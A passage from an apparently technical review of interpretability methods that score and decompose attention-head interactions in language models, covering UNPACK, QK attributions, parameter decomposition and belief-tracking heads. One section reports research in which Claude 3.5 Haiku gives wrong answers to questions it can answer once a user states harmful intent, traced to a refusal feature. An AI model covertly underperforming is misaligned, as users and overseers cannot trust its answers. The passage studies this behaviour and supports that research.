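| Duplicate-token to inhibition | 13 (35%) | 4 (91%) | 1 (95%) |
| Induction to inhibition | 3 (66%) | 5 (93%) | 2 (96%) |
| Previous-token to induction | 10 (36%) | 3 (98%) | 9 (88%) |

In every row, the best rank is in the branch that Wang and colleagues identified by path patching. (Chen and colleagues count the two middle rows as one link.) UNPACK therefore finds the value links into the inhibition heads. Both ACC++ and the diagram by Yamagiwa and colleagues miss these links.

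The same rankings contain a link that path patching does not support. Duplicate-token head 3.0 appears in the query branch of the induction heads in every run, with a median rank of 1, but Wang and colleagues found no significant effect from patching the induction heads' queries at the second "John". This may be because the credit shares, unlike the interaction score, do not subtract what a component adds at competing positions. A head that raised all of an induction head's scores equally could receive a lot of credit without changing where the induction head attends.

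The heads in layer 0 are a larger problem. When Chen and colleagues included them, these heads filled the top of most rankings, and the other roles dropped by about ten places. In the division that started at the name movers, five layer-0 heads together received about 55% of the credit, while inhibition head 8.6 received 1.5%.

To test whether this credit depended on the task, Chen and colleagues ran matched control prompts in which no name repeats. The five layer-0 heads still appeared in every run and received slightly more of the credit, while the heads that path patching had found mostly lost theirs. Among the inhibition heads' inputs, the share of duplicate-token head 3.0 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and that of induction head 5.5 fell from 3.0% to 0.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the layer-0 heads act like a constant bias, contributing to every prompt regardless of the task.

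This explanation can't be complete for heads 0.1 and 0.10, which are duplicate-token heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. A head can write on every prompt but write something different when a name repeats, and the amount of credit does not reflect this difference. On the control prompts, 0.10's share among the inhibition heads' inputs fell by a quarter while 0.1's rose by a third, though a share can rise just because other heads' shares fell.

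The single forward pass was not enough to distinguish the heads specific to the task from those that are always active. Chen and colleagues also needed matched control prompts, which they note aren't always available. They had none for the year-comparison task, so they could only remove layer 0 from the rankings. After that, each of the four groups of components they checked, all identified by earlier patching experiments, had a member in the top four.

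### Attention scores as sums over pairs of features

UNPACK shows which component contributed to a score but not what the contribution means. Kamath and colleagues divide the score by meaning instead. They use sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite the stream at each position as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is a direction $f_i$ with an activation $a_i$, and researchers label it by looking at the text on which it is active. Whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce is left over as an error term. Putting these sums into both sides of the attention score gives

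$$\text{score}(d,s) = \sum_{i,j} a_i(d)\, a_j(s)\;\, f_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_j \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}.$$

Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions and list them in order of size. Each term pairs a feature at the destination with a feature at the source. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that the factor $f_i^{\top} W_{QK} f_j$ does not depend on the prompt. It can be computed in advance for any pair of features, and running the model then supplies the two activations that multiply it.

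These terms explain where a head attends, so a second quantity has to show which heads to examine. When one feature influences another at a later position, several heads may carry the influence. The head loading is the part that head $h$ carried:

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(f_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, f_s\big)\, A^{h}_{ts},$$

where $s$ and $t$ now stand for the sending and receiving features and their positions. This formula takes the attention weight as given, and the QK attributions then explain that weight.

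The calculation is manageable only between neighbouring layers, because the number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a dictionary for the residual stream at every layer, so that no connection passes through more than one head. The drawbacks are that features no longer have a linear influence through MLP layers, and that an explanation may hold only for prompts similar to the one it came from.

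### "Aunt Sally"

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier tracing method treated attention patterns as fixed, so it could show that the model produced "Sally" because something had moved "Sally" forward from earlier in the prompt, but not why the heads attended to that word.

Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to narrow the search to a small set of heads that attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally". According to the QK attributions, a general preference for names raises these heads' scores, and so does a match with a feature for the names of aunts and uncles, which is active at "Sally". To test the second effect, they scaled the feature down at "Sally", but only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, so the information the heads would copy stayed the same. The model stopped repeating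 "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

Kamath and colleagues also traced how information about "Aunt" had reached "Sally". Another group of heads attends from "Sally" to the word before it and writes a feature indicating that the previous token was "Aunt". This is the familiar previous-token step, but the main feature pair behind the attention is a first name at the destination and a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the source. These heads therefore seem to find the preceding word partly by its content. The researchers left the role of position for later work.

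When the aunt is called "Mary Sue", two matches increase the head's attention to "Sue". One pairs "Mary" with a feature for the token after "Mary", as in standard induction, and the other pairs aunt names with aunt names. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with aunt names, are weak, so the head's QK matrix carries at least two independent channels on this prompt.

Two questions about bananas show why it matters which head carries an influence. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Fairly similar features at "banana" feed both answers, but different heads carry them. One group of heads attends when the colour fits the object, and the other when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The weights are consistent with this account, since the eigenvalues of the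 QK matrix tend to be positive for the first group and negative for the second. Kamath and colleagues could check this without using any features.

### Multiple choice, with and without harmful intent

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The heads that copy the letter "B" to later tokens attend to the second option because a "correct answer" feature is active there. This feature interacts with a feature at the destination that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. It also interacts with the constant bias term, so the heads favour correct answers even in other settings. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the feature on the right option and added it to a wrong one, the model's answer changed as this explanation predicts. They couldn't determine how the model identifies the correct option,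 because the inputs from other tokens were mostly in the error terms.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied the method to a case where Haiku gives wrong answers to questions it can answer. Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when the user first stated a harmful purpose. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases and still matched the query. But a feature at the destination for refusing and offering an alternative now interacted with features for harmful content in the options, and this second pairing lowered the attention scores. The fixed factor for this pairing was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features in the same head.

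Suppressing the two features had different effects, even though each term in the sum is a product and removing either feature should remove the term. Suppressing the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%, even when the researchers did so only in the queries of some middle-layer heads. Suppressing the harm feature on the right option did not work consistently. Adding the harm feature to the wrong option, which should lower the attention there, restored accuracy to 81%.

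Anthropic suggests that several features may represent harm, so removing one leaves the others in place, and notes that the error terms also interact with the refusal feature. Both explanations arise because the method depends on a learned dictionary. If the dictionary splits one property into several features, each gets its own modest term in the list, and the effect of deleting any one of them is weak evidence about the property as a whole.

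One way to reduce this dependence is to look directly for low-dimensional subspaces of a head's queries and keys. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, using differences in how queries and keys vary together. High scores arise when a query and a key line up within one of these subspaces.

Competition between positions is harder to deal with. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs at every position, including those that lower a score, but they have to search the lists by hand to find what kept a head from attending to other positions, which was what mattered in the harmful-intent case.

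### Contribution and causal effect in larger tests

UNPACK and QK attributions both describe the run that took place. An ablation measures a different run, in which later components receive different inputs and may respond to them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared these two kinds of measurement in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport someone plays. For each layer, they calculated how much it added directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts.

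For most prompts and layers, ablating a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's direct contribution, even though ablation removes that contribution and may also disrupt later layers. The two measurements were poorly correlated except in the late layers. McGrath and colleagues found two causes. In their examples, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more, much as the backup heads do in the IOI circuit. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. Layer 18's direct contribution therefore overstated how much the answer depended on it, and ablation alone would have underrated the layer.

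Kamath and colleagues had to alter many heads at once for "Aunt Sally", which suggests the same kind of compensation, this time in where heads attend.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, state the condition under which contributions do predict interventions. Take a set of heads $H$ and let $F(H)$ be the sum of their direct contributions to a change in the model's answer. Let $N(H)$ be how much of the change disappears when one removes the heads. Then

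$$|N(H) - F(H)| \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ bounds everything the sum leaves out, such as changes in normalisation and the responses of later components. The proof is short because $\varepsilon$ is defined as a limit on just those effects. Nothing guarantees that it is small, and Li and colleagues say so. The result is useful mainly because it identifies what a researcher has to measure before trusting a list of contributions.

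In their own experiments on Pythia-410M, they used contributions only to shortlist 192 of the model's 384 heads. They then chose the final sets by intervening on several heads together. The prompts contained long runs of two symbols in different proportions, which shifted the model's preference between two answer words. Removing the chosen sets, which had 1 to 12 heads each, eliminated 65.5 to 91.6% of this shift, compared with 2 to 7% for random sets of the same size from the same layers. Removing eight heads chosen using only symbols also lowered accuracy on written reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets.

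A disagreement between contribution and ablation can also mean that the ablation was done incorrectly. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a natural way to switch off a head: zeroing a slice of the attention layer's output. The output weights have already mixed the heads together by that point, so the slice does not belong to any one head. On a copying task, this method's results had almost no correlation (0.057) with those of a correct ablation, and the two methods had none of their five most important heads in common.

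### The same heads over a large body of text

A feature pair that explains a head on one prompt may be a small part of what the head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined one of Haiku's answer-selection heads on ordinary text and found that none of the examples on which it was most active was a multiple-choice question. In every case they examined, the head copies content from the attended token, but the features that direct its attention vary. In one text, those features mark the right sentiment label, and in another they concern which speaker comes next in a dialogue.

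Luger and colleagues think the head's one general function is to attend to whatever the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to output. They found some support for this in the weights. When they passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights, the features that ended up closest to it were other markers of relevant content, even though these are almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the stream itself. But they had studied only a handful of examples, and they admit that their description is too vague to test properly.

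This broader role may also account for a result that seems to contradict the multiple-choice explanation. The blog post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* reports tests on Llama 3 models in which the question came either before or after the options. When the question comes last, the model cannot mark an option as correct while reading it, because it has not yet read the question. Some models still answered more than 90% of the questions correctly in both formats, and nearly the same heads contributed most to the answers. The post concludes that a "correct answer" feature cannot be the main mechanism. But a list of heads is not enough to support that conclusion because, as the post acknowledges, one head can respond to different features on different prompts. Feature pairs for the two formats, which the post does not include, would help to settle this.

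Another of Haiku's heads does have several unrelated functions. Earlier work had found that it helps the model track the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also joins the pieces of long words and of years, which the model splits in two (1776 becomes "1" and "776"). The feature pairs on single examples suggested that the head did this for every year from 1000 to 1999, but when they tried each year in turn, it attended strongly only up to 1986.

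The third case involves communication between two heads. In 98% of 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to a country, one of them wrongly, a head in the middle layers attends from the country to the foreign city more than to any of the others. The head's query and key weights produce this preference. A country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions in the residual stream (an average cosine of 0.17), but the head's query for the country and its keys for those cities point in opposed directions (−0.47).

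The pattern was much harder to see on ordinary text. In one passage, the head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest feature pair matched Ivory Coast at the destination with Zambia at the source. Luger and colleagues traced the Zambia features to an earlier head, which attends from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and writes those features at the position of "a". The later head's keys read them, so this is key composition, which neither head's attention pattern would have revealed alone.

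When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" dropped to 8%, as expected if the head avoids matching pairs. With 51 other African countries, the median was 27%, far below the original 87%, so a mismatch between countries explains only part of the original attention. They do not report removing the earlier head's output, which would show how much of the rest depends on it.

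## Static and data-dependent scores for the same pieces of weight

A single score for a pair of heads is hard to interpret when one head has several unrelated functions, as Luger and colleagues found in Haiku, or when several heads share one function, as in Singh and colleagues' small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weights into small pieces without assuming that each piece belongs to one head. It scores pairs of pieces in two ways, once almost entirely from the weights and once with the activations from a particular prompt. Since both scores describe the same pairs, comparing them shows when a link that is strong in the weights is also used on that prompt.

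They trained the model themselves on part of the Pile, a public collection of text. It has 67 million parameters, four layers of six heads each, and a 768-dimensional residual stream.

### Splitting the weights

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta .$$

Each piece reads one direction $v_c$ of its input and outputs one direction $u_c$, and $\Delta$ is the part of the matrix that the pieces don't reproduce. The singular value decomposition has a similar form, but its directions are always perpendicular and depend only on the matrix. VPD's pieces can outnumber the matrix's dimensions, their directions need not be perpendicular, and they come from a training process that favours pieces the model rarely needs.

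A second network, trained alongside the pieces, predicts which ones the model needs at each token. A piece counts as unneeded if removing some or all of it hardly changes the model's predictions, no matter how much of the other unneeded pieces is also removed. During training, VPD removes unneeded pieces in random combinations and also searches for the combinations that change the predictions most.

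This strict definition rules out a trivial solution in which each training text has its own piece that produces the right predictions for that text alone. Each text would then need only its own piece, but leaving some of the others in place would ruin the predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were still in use after training. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each token. In layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero), the query matrix has 15 pieces in use and the key matrix has 48, so there are only 720 pairs to examine.

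### A static and a data-dependent strength

A layer's query matrix contains the query weights of all six heads. One piece of it reads a single direction $v_q$ but has a separate output $u_q^h$ for each head $h$, so it can affect the queries of several heads. Key pieces work in the same way. Multiplying queries by keys gives each head's attention score as a sum over pairs of pieces:

$$\text{score}^h(d,s) = \sum_{q,k} (v_q \cdot x_d)\,\big[(u_q^h)^{\top} R_\tau\, u_k^h\big]\,(v_k \cdot x_s) \;+\; \text{terms with } \Delta .$$

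Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the streams after normalisation, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation that the position embeddings apply when the source is $\tau$ tokens before the destination. Bushnaq and colleagues call each term in the sum the pair's Data-Dependent Interaction Strength. These terms have the same form as Kamath and colleagues' QK attributions, with pieces of weight in place of features. Together with the terms containing $\Delta$, they add up exactly to the attention score. The $\Delta$ terms seem to matter little, because leaving $\Delta$ out of every matrix raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.72.

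Static Interaction Strength leaves out the activations:

$$S^h_{qk}(\tau) = s_q\, s_k\, \lVert v_q\rVert\, \lVert v_k\rVert\; (u_q^h)^{\top} R_\tau\, u_k^h .$$

Only the signs $s_q$ and $s_k$ in this formula come from data. Each is 1 or −1, depending on whether the piece's average activation is positive or negative at tokens where the model's output depends on that piece. Without them, the product of weights could be positive for a link that nearly always lowers the attention score, because one of the two pieces usually has a negative activation.

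Dividing each activation by the length of the direction it was measured along shows how the two strengths are related:

$$\text{data-dependent strength} = S^h_{qk}(\tau) \times a_q(d) \times a_k(s), \qquad a_q(d) = s_q\,\frac{v_q \cdot x_d}{\lVert v_q\rVert},$$

with $a_k(s)$ defined in the same way. If the static strength is 0.5 and the two activities are 6 and 4, the pair adds 12 to the score. If the key piece is inactive at the source, the pair adds nothing, however large its static strength.

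Despite its name, the static strength depends on data as well as weights. Its signs come from data, and so do the pieces, which VPD finds by running the model on text. A single sign can also be misleading, because some pieces seemed to have two unrelated functions, one when their activation was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. The static strength has the wrong sign for one of these functions.

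### Recent tokens and syntax boundaries

Bushnaq and colleagues used both strengths to study attention in layer 1. The table lists the four pairs of pieces behind the behaviours they examined.

| Behaviour | Query piece and where it is active | Key piece and where it is active | Heads with the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attending to recent tokens | 316, almost everywhere | 329, almost everywhere | 1.1 and several others |
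| Attending to syntax boundaries | 316, almost everywhere | 119, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks | almost all |
| Detecting "it is" | 308, verbs such as "is" and "seems" | 218, "it" | 1.3, weakly 1.5 |
| Detecting "there is" | 308, verbs such as "is" and "seems" | 485, mainly "there", also "here" and "it" | 1.3 and 1.5 |

Head 1.1 gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token. Pieces 316 and 329 are the largest query and key pieces in the layer, and they are necessary on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Their static strength is high for the nearest tokens and weak or negative for tokens further back. If it were the same at every distance and the pieces were equally active at every position, softmax would cancel their contribution. Several other heads in the layer show the same pattern, and many of them also give the previous token substantial attention.

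Ablation confirmed the link. Removing query piece 316 sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query piece had no visible effect. Since removing 316 also removes its links to every other key piece, Bushnaq and colleagues then subtracted only the contribution of its pairing with key piece 329 from the attention scores on individual prompts, and attention to recent tokens again collapsed. This is close to the easiest case for a static score, because both pieces are active nearly all the time and only the distance between the tokens varies.

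The link between 316 and 119 depends much more on the text. The model needs key piece 119 on only 16% of tokens, mostly syntax boundaries but also some common words such as "the" and "and". The pair's static strength is highest at longer distances, but the pair raises a score only where a source token activates 119. On individual prompts, the pair contributed substantially to most heads' attention to full stops, commas and line breaks.

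Head 1.4 attends to these boundaries many tokens back, heads 1.0 and 1.5 only a few tokens back, and head 1.2 only weakly and to very recent ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that in some heads other pairs outweigh this pair at long distances. One pair's static strength cannot show this because it leaves out the other pairs' contributions. The evidence is weaker than for recent tokens because they report no ablation of key piece 119.

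### An active piece with nothing to match

Query piece 308 is active on most linking verbs, but it often has little effect on the model's predictions, even where it is strongly active, as at "is" in "the challenge is enormous". The predictions do depend on it in phrases such as "there was a risk".

This may be because query piece 308 has strong static links to two key pieces, one active on "it" and the other mainly on "there". The query piece can be as active in "he is" as in "it is", but "he" does not activate either key piece. Suppose the static strength is 0.5 and the query piece's activity at "is" is 6. If "it" activates the key piece at 4, the pair adds 0.5 × 6 × 4 = 12 to the attention score, but if "he" activates it at only 0.1, the pair adds 0.5 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the weights, or only at the query piece's activity, would expect the link to matter in both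 phrases.

The match between pieces is cruder than the grammatical pattern it seems to detect. For example, a verb late in a prompt can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The two links also seem to move much the same information, since the model is most likely to need the same four value pieces alongside either key piece. A fifth value piece goes mainly with the key piece for "there".

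Bushnaq and colleagues reached this explanation by comparing examples and contributions. They did not remove the two key pieces to check whether 308 would then become unnecessary. A piece can also be unnecessary because later layers cancel its effect or don't use it, so the lack of a matching key is a likely explanation but not the only possible one.

### Overlap along the directions that data use

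Heads that attend to the same tokens may still copy different information. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the heads' OV matrices using data-weighted subspace similarity. Unlike the Projection Kernel, this measure gives more weight to directions along which the residual stream varies more.

Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the streams at the tokens of interest. Multiplying a head's OV matrix by the square root of $C$ stretches the directions along which those streams vary a lot and shrinks the others:

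$$\tilde W_h = W_{OV}^h\, C^{1/2}, \qquad M_h^{\text{read}} = \tilde W_h^{\top} \tilde W_h, \qquad M_h^{\text{write}} = \tilde W_h \tilde W_h^{\top} .$$

The similarity of two heads $a$ and $b$ is then

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(M_a M_b)}{\lVert M_a\rVert_F\, \lVert M_b\rVert_F},$$

computed separately for reading and writing. It is 0 if the heads share no directions and 1 if they use the same directions in the same proportions.

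Suppose one head reads two perpendicular directions equally strongly, and another reads one of those and a third direction. Without weighting, their read similarity is 0.5. If the stream's variance is 9 along the shared direction and 1 along the other two, the similarity rises to 0.99. If the variance is 1 along the shared direction and 9 along the other two, it falls to 0.01.

Without weighting, two random heads of this size would have an average similarity of 128/897, or about 0.14. The weighted version has no such formula, so Bushnaq and colleagues simulated random matrices and weighted them by the same data. Unlike Yamagiwa and colleagues' random subspaces, this baseline accounts for the uneven spread of the data.

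All the heads in layer 1 except 1.4 seemed to take part in attending to recent tokens. The subspaces they read were about as similar as expected by chance, or slightly less, and the subspaces they wrote to were at or slightly above chance. For syntax boundaries, the comparison used only tokens where the model needed key piece 119. The heads again read fairly different subspaces, but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than random matrices would.

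Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that several heads with the same attention behaviour can together read more information than one head could. They describe the effects for recent tokens as very weak, and chance-level overlap does not mean that the heads copy entirely separate information. Still, the fact that two heads attend to the same tokens is poor evidence that they copy the same content.

These comparisons are between heads in the same layer, so they measure similarity rather than communication. The Composition Score, which compares heads in different layers, could use the same weighting.

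### Whether the head is the right unit

Scoring pairs of heads treats each head as a sensible unit of analysis. But head 1.1 helps attend to both recent tokens and syntax boundaries, and it shares both behaviours with other heads. Merullo and colleagues split each head into singular directions, which helps to separate functions within a head but does not bring together the parts of a function that several heads share. According to *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, which employs several of the researchers, no earlier method could automatically identify attention computations that span heads.

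The head still matters in this analysis because softmax operates separately in each head, and a pair of pieces has a different static strength in each. The same pair can therefore produce short-range attention in one head and long-range attention in another.

VPD may also favour pieces that span heads, because its training penalises the number of pieces needed and one piece can cover every head in a layer that reads the same direction. Even if several heads learned to read that direction independently, VPD would probably represent them with a single piece. Ablating piece 316 removes its direction from all the heads' queries at once, so the result shows that these heads all rely on that direction, but not that they depend on one another. Reading a common direction is also consistent with Song and colleagues' proposal that many heads use one shared subspace.

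The pieces also vary between runs. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with a different random seed and matched each piece to its closest counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.52 for the directions the pieces read, 0.48 for the directions they output, and 0.28 for whole pieces. Untrained pieces scored 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01, so the two runs agree far more than chance would predict but don't produce the same pieces. In the method's favour, the number of pieces in use hardly changed when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight.

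The labels are also only approximate, since the model predicts less well without the pieces labelled unneeded. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the needed pieces, the prediction loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how they applied the labels. The original model had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training. They also searched for combinations of unneeded pieces whose removal would do the most harm. After 20 search steps, the altered predictions differed from the original ones by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Pieces that are unneeded one at a time can therefore matter together, like the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit.

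### A small model and mostly one layer

The decomposition covered only the model's 28 million parameters outside its token embeddings, far fewer than the models people use have. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale, but they have not yet shown that it works on larger models. A reader of the post asked whether the method depends on each piece mattering for only a few tokens, and suggested that the most important circuits may be active on many. VPD found pieces 316 and 329 even though the model needs them almost everywhere, which partly answers the question.

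A greater limitation for comparing heads in different layers is that both strengths describe how queries and keys match within one layer. They don't show which earlier heads wrote the information that the pieces read, and Bushnaq and colleagues leave a detailed study of links between attention layers to future work.

The researchers traced one such link on the prompt "< u , v", where the model predicts ">" next with a probability of 55%. In layer 1, heads move information about "<" to the position of "v", partly through the links for recent tokens and syntax boundaries. Layer 1's output then contributes to layer 2 queries that match keys for opening brackets. This is query composition, but between pieces instead of whole heads.

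Removing layer 1's attention output at "v" lowered the probability of ">" to 1.5%. Removing layer 2's lowered it to 2% and raised the probability of ")" from 8% to 28%, so the model still predicted a closing bracket but favoured the wrong kind. But these ablations removed everything the traced attention pieces wrote at that position, including what travelled by other routes. The evidence for the specific link comes from gradients, which measure the response to a very small change and can underestimate an effect when attention is already almost complete.

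### From an intervention to the weights

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked in the opposite order on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They first found a subspace that affected the model's answers, then checked which heads' weights read from it.

Prakash and colleagues used short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. They argue that the final token's residual stream first holds a pointer indicating whether the answer is the first or second drink. Later heads use the pointer to attend to the right drink and copy its name.

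They tested this by replacing the final token's stream with the stream from another story. The correct answer was "coffee", the second drink, in the original story and "tea", the first drink, in the other. When they replaced the stream at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was wrong for both prompts. After layer 56, the same replacement produced "tea". The stream therefore seems to hold the drink's position in the order of drinks in the middle layers and the word itself later.

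To find the pointer's subspace, Prakash and colleagues stored the streams from 500 prompts, computed their singular directions, and trained a mask to select as few of them as possible while still producing the expected answer. If $P$ projects onto the selected directions, the intervention is

$$x_{\text{new}} = P\,x_{\text{other}} + (I - P)\,x_{\text{original}} .$$

Replacing only this subspace changed the answers in the same way as replacing the whole stream. They then measured how strongly each head's queries read the subspace:

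$$\text{alignment}_h = \lVert \tilde W_Q^h\, S \rVert_F ,$$

where the columns of $S$ are the selected directions and $\tilde W_Q^h$ is the head's part of the layer's query matrix after rescaling each column of that matrix to length 1. The heads whose queries aligned with the pointer's subspace were in later layers, which fits the interventions. A similar test found that the heads whose values aligned with the subspace for the drink's name were also mainly in later layers.

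An advantage of this order is that the subspace is already known to affect the answer before anyone compares weights. But the alignment shows only which heads could use the subspace. Prakash and colleagues give no chance level for the alignment and did not ablate the best-aligned heads to test them. Rescaling the columns also changes the directions that a head appears to read. The test covers query and value weights, so it identifies heads that may read the subspace but not the heads that wrote to it.

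Interventions on the whole stream gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but Prakash and colleagues did not search for subspaces in those models because doing so required too much computation. They also tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on stories from BigToM, an existing benchmark. The pointer appeared in nearly the same layers, 33 to 51, but occupied a significantly different subspace. The heads that align best with the pointer on one set of stories may therefore not align best on another.
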